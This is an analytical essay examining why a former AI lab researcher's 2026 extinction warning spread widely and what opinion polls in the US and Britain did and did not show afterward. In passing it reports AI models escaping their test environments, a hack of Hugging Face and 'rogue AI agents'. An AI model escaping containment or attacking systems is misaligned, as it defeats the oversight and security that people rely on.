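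Participants in an online discussion of the spring poll, *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, had doubts about what it measured. One compared it with a survey in which over half of young people said climate change had doomed humanity, although support for green parties had hardly surged. Another thought YouGov's wording probably biased the answers. A biased question can still reveal a change if the bias stays the same, so this objection matters more for the 46% figure than for the comparison with November.

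### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry over data centres. When Hinton quit, AI was "mostly a story of astonishment" and there was no backlash yet. Three separate trackers found that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Lichtenberg argues that by September, people who resented AI over their electricity bills were receptive to warnings that it might kill them.

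February's two warnings don't fit this explanation well. Sharma's resignation and Shumer's essay both appeared before most Americans opposed data centres, yet after two days the essay had about 65 times as many views. A warning about AI could therefore already reach a huge audience, and something other than public mood limited the reach of Sharma's. However, Shumer wrote about jobs rather than catastrophe, so readers in February may have been ready for a warning about jobs but not for one about catastrophe.

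It is also unclear how dislike of data centres turns into fear of extinction. In March, Quinnipiac University asked opponents of a local data centre about three possible reasons. Electricity costs were a reason for 72%, water use for 64% and noise for 41%. Distrust of AI itself wasn't on the list, so the poll can't show how many opponents already feared the technology.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, says earlier warnings failed to catch on. He thinks events in AI then made people more receptive, and names OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July and its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Coxon similarly told Wired that his reach was due to timing and to recent cases of AI models escaping their test environments.

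This fits the dates better than the data-centre explanation, since Sharma resigned before those escapes and Coxon after them. But most people in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face hack. It may have primed the AI enthusiasts and journalists who first shared Coxon's thread more than the millions who saw it later.

Lambert also says that "fear sells", but that can't explain the difference between Coxon and Sharma, because Sharma's message was frightening too. In the Upworthy headline tests, fearful words slightly reduced clicks.

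The messages differed more than Fortune's account suggests. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the sentence he quotes from it criticises a company's priorities and mentions no deaths. Sharma warned of a peril with no obvious cause or date. Coxon said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030 or so. That claim has a single clear meaning, which Galtung and Ruge thought made an event newsworthy. His former colleagues then publicly agreed with him, which made one young employee's opinion look like a confession by a famous company and gave reporters something to write about on the second day.

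Chance may have mattered too. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can start with something as arbitrary as which accounts share a post first, and it can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. Only X has the data to check how this one started. But a cascade would make public agreement look greater than it was, so one might expect the polls to have moved less than the view counts suggest.

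### The public relations allegation

Coxon had prepared his announcement. The Journal had its story ready, as reporters do for an embargoed product launch. Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview the same day with Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to amplify his posts. Lambert calls this normal practice and describes the result as "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, because nobody involved knew how far it would go.

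Others were less charitable. By 10 September, Bolt (2026) had written on the conservative site Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that the affair had become more complicated. Five days later, the veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel published *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt and that Coxon is a strong technical researcher, but complains that the press told the story of a programmer who became alarmed by his own work. In Goertzel's account, Coxon belonged to a network of people worried about AI catastrophe before he joined either company, and that network helped him choose his timing.

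On 24 September the online publication Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, alleged that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, reposted the allegation on the forum Free Republic. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any third-party organisation. One of Pirate Wires' sources also said that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares, another well-known advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

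The parts of the allegation differ in importance. A man who receives hundreds of interview requests might well get help scheduling them, and that help would be little evidence of why the requests came. Interviews booked for Soares in advance would suggest that somebody had planned the coverage. If the account is right, Coxon's denial was also misleading, and readers had an interest in knowing who was helping him. But a publicist can get a client onto television much more easily than she can get him 169 million views, and help with publicity has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

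Some critics suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a communications blunder or an attempt to use fear as marketing. Coxon replied that he had left before his shares vested and would gain nothing if Anthropic's value rose. When a journalist accused him of "doomer posting", he pointed to public statements by the companies' own chief executives.

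### What critics said about the claims

Lambert defends Coxon's sincerity but is more critical of the claim that spread. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on infrastructure seriously. He regrets that the view of the risk that reached the public was the most extreme one. He also thinks many employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, live in a bubble that distorts their forecasts. If Coxon's colleagues all share that bubble, their confirmation is weaker evidence, though they also see unreleased models that outsiders don't.

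He also complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things, and the coverage supports this. Axios reports that Hinton sees a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction. Fortune uses the same numbers for "AI-driven catastrophe", which could leave most people alive. Axios puts Hinton's figures beside Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is vaguer still. It also quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, as expecting to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it "without more robust alignment". This prediction is conditional, but a reader who saw all four statements together might well take them for estimates of the same thing.

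Gizmodo objected that none of this was new, and Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believed. But agenda-setting doesn't require new information, because a fact specialists have known for years can still be news to nearly everyone else. Axios attributed the start of the panic to millions of people discovering for the first time that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction.

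### Polls taken after the warnings

For Politico's poll, one of the quickest, the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. About half thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

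Those three answers add up to 63%, and press coverage overstated the worry behind them. Landymore's headline described the majority as "terrified", although the question was about the size of a risk and the largest group chose "moderate". International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) similarly overstated the results of a Quinnipiac poll released on 30 September, in which 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone with very little worry could still say they were somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen.

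None of these figures shows a change in opinion, because neither pollster seems to have asked the same question earlier in the year. Quinnipiac's 73% can't be compared with the 43% in YouGov's November 2023 poll, because YouGov asked whether AI *will* cause the end of the human race. A more recent poll of voters by The Argument, an American magazine, found around the start of June that about a quarter thought human extinction from AI was likely. But people can call a risk "significant" without thinking the outcome is likely, so that poll can't serve as a baseline for Politico's either.

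Quinnipiac repeated one broad question. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good, compared with 55% and 34% in March. If the September poll had about the same margin of error as the March one (3.3 points), the margin of error for the change would be about 4.7 points, so the share expecting harm is unlikely to have risen by more than about three points. That share had already risen 11 points before the Hugging Face hack or Coxon's resignation, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

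This is good evidence that the warnings didn't make Americans more negative about AI in general. It is much weaker evidence about their views on extinction, since the question was about daily life. Someone could come to believe in September that AI may kill everyone within ten years and still expect it to help with everyday tasks like email in the meantime.

Opposition to data centres rose over the same six months. In March, 65% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they opposed one in their community, and in September 72% did. Chance would not easily explain an increase that large. The increase makes the flat result on harm more striking, because it shows that a Quinnipiac poll could pick up a change in opinion about AI over that period.

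Quinnipiac University also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or autonomous AI agents doing harm. Misuse by humans was the greater worry for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Coxon had warned about AI that nobody can control, but after three weeks of that coverage most people were still more worried about misuse. The 33% may still be an increase, since there is no earlier figure to compare it with, and people who had to choose one danger may have feared both. In a CBS News poll, described in *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

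Support for a halt depended heavily on the options pollsters offered. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate their systems' safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Many people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have accepted a milder option.

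### Liberals, conservatives and the missing dates

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows the largest change in any of these polls. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

The 19-point change may not be due to Coxon. YouGov appears to number its articles in order, and the one reporting this change falls between an article on a poll of 28–31 August and one on British opinion from about 18 September. It therefore probably came out in the first half of September, and YouGov could have done the interviews before or after Coxon resigned on the 8th. Even if the interviews came afterwards, the comparison covers three years, in which Donald Trump returned to office and sided with the AI industry.

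The political gap had begun to appear before September. In an earlier YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question didn't mention AI, and Democrats and liberals aren't the same group, but the gap was in the same direction.

September's news may have widened the gap between the parties. An Economist/YouGov poll on 18–21 September found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). The gap was smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. Trump voters seem willing to agree that there is some danger but more reluctant to call it grave. Trump had dismissed the warnings while Sanders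 was campaigning on them, and voters often take their cue from politicians they trust. Cruz's reaction shows that the parties hadn't completely divided, at least in the first two days.

British opinion could help separate the effect of the warnings from that of American politics. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) shows that by 10 September the firm was asking Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. About a week later, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its subject to that week's warnings. If worry also rose in Britain, Trump and the approaching midterm elections are probably not the whole explanation. But "impact" covers jobs as well as extinction, and the Hugging Face hack had also been news in Britain.

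### What else happened in September

Even a perfect pair of polls from August and late September could not have isolated the effect of Coxon's thread, because much other AI news could also have affected opinion. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. In August, new findings about the Hugging Face hack kept it in the news. Amodei's essay, OpenAI's disclosure of six more incidents on 16 September and the news of the Medicare breach on the 24th all followed Coxon's thread. Quinnipiac's summary of its September results mentions "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which could refer to any of these.

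Some of this news was a response to Coxon. Amodei might not have published his essay that week without the resignation, in which case the essay's influence on opinion is an indirect effect of the thread. The Medicare breach had happened in June and would presumably have come out anyway. Polls can't separate the effects of news that Coxon prompted from those of other news, so any change in opinion can only be attributed to the month's news as a whole.

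A survey already under way on 8 September would have come closest to isolating the thread's effect, but none seems to have been published. If a pollster had asked 1,000 people the same questions in the four days before the announcement and another 1,000 in the four days after it, the two groups would have differed by little except Coxon and the immediate reaction to him. A change of more than about 4.4 points would have been unlikely to arise by chance. The pollster would still have had to check that worried people weren't quicker to answer the survey once AI was in the headlines.

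### October and November

General unease about AI was still high several weeks later, but much of it predated September. In the late-September AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% said AI was developing too fast, compared with 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. In the May poll, 51% were pessimistic about AI's effect on society and 25% were optimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Different pollsters ran the two polls, so the lower September figure doesn't show that worry fell, but a large majority already thought AI was moving too fast before the public had heard of Coxon.

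The rise that Pew found in its mid-October survey could be a lasting effect of the September warnings, but it could equally be an effect of the summer's hacking incidents. Worry also rose about schools and the environment, which Coxon hadn't mentioned.

At the end of October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The headline suggested that this opposition might affect the midterms, but there is little sign that it did, since AI was still a second-tier issue in October's polls of voters' priorities.

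In June, The Argument's staff had discussed what could make AI matter more to voters. They compared it to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. One staff member, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that for AI it would take "a crisis". Coxon's thread warned of a crisis, but voters in November had still not lived through one.
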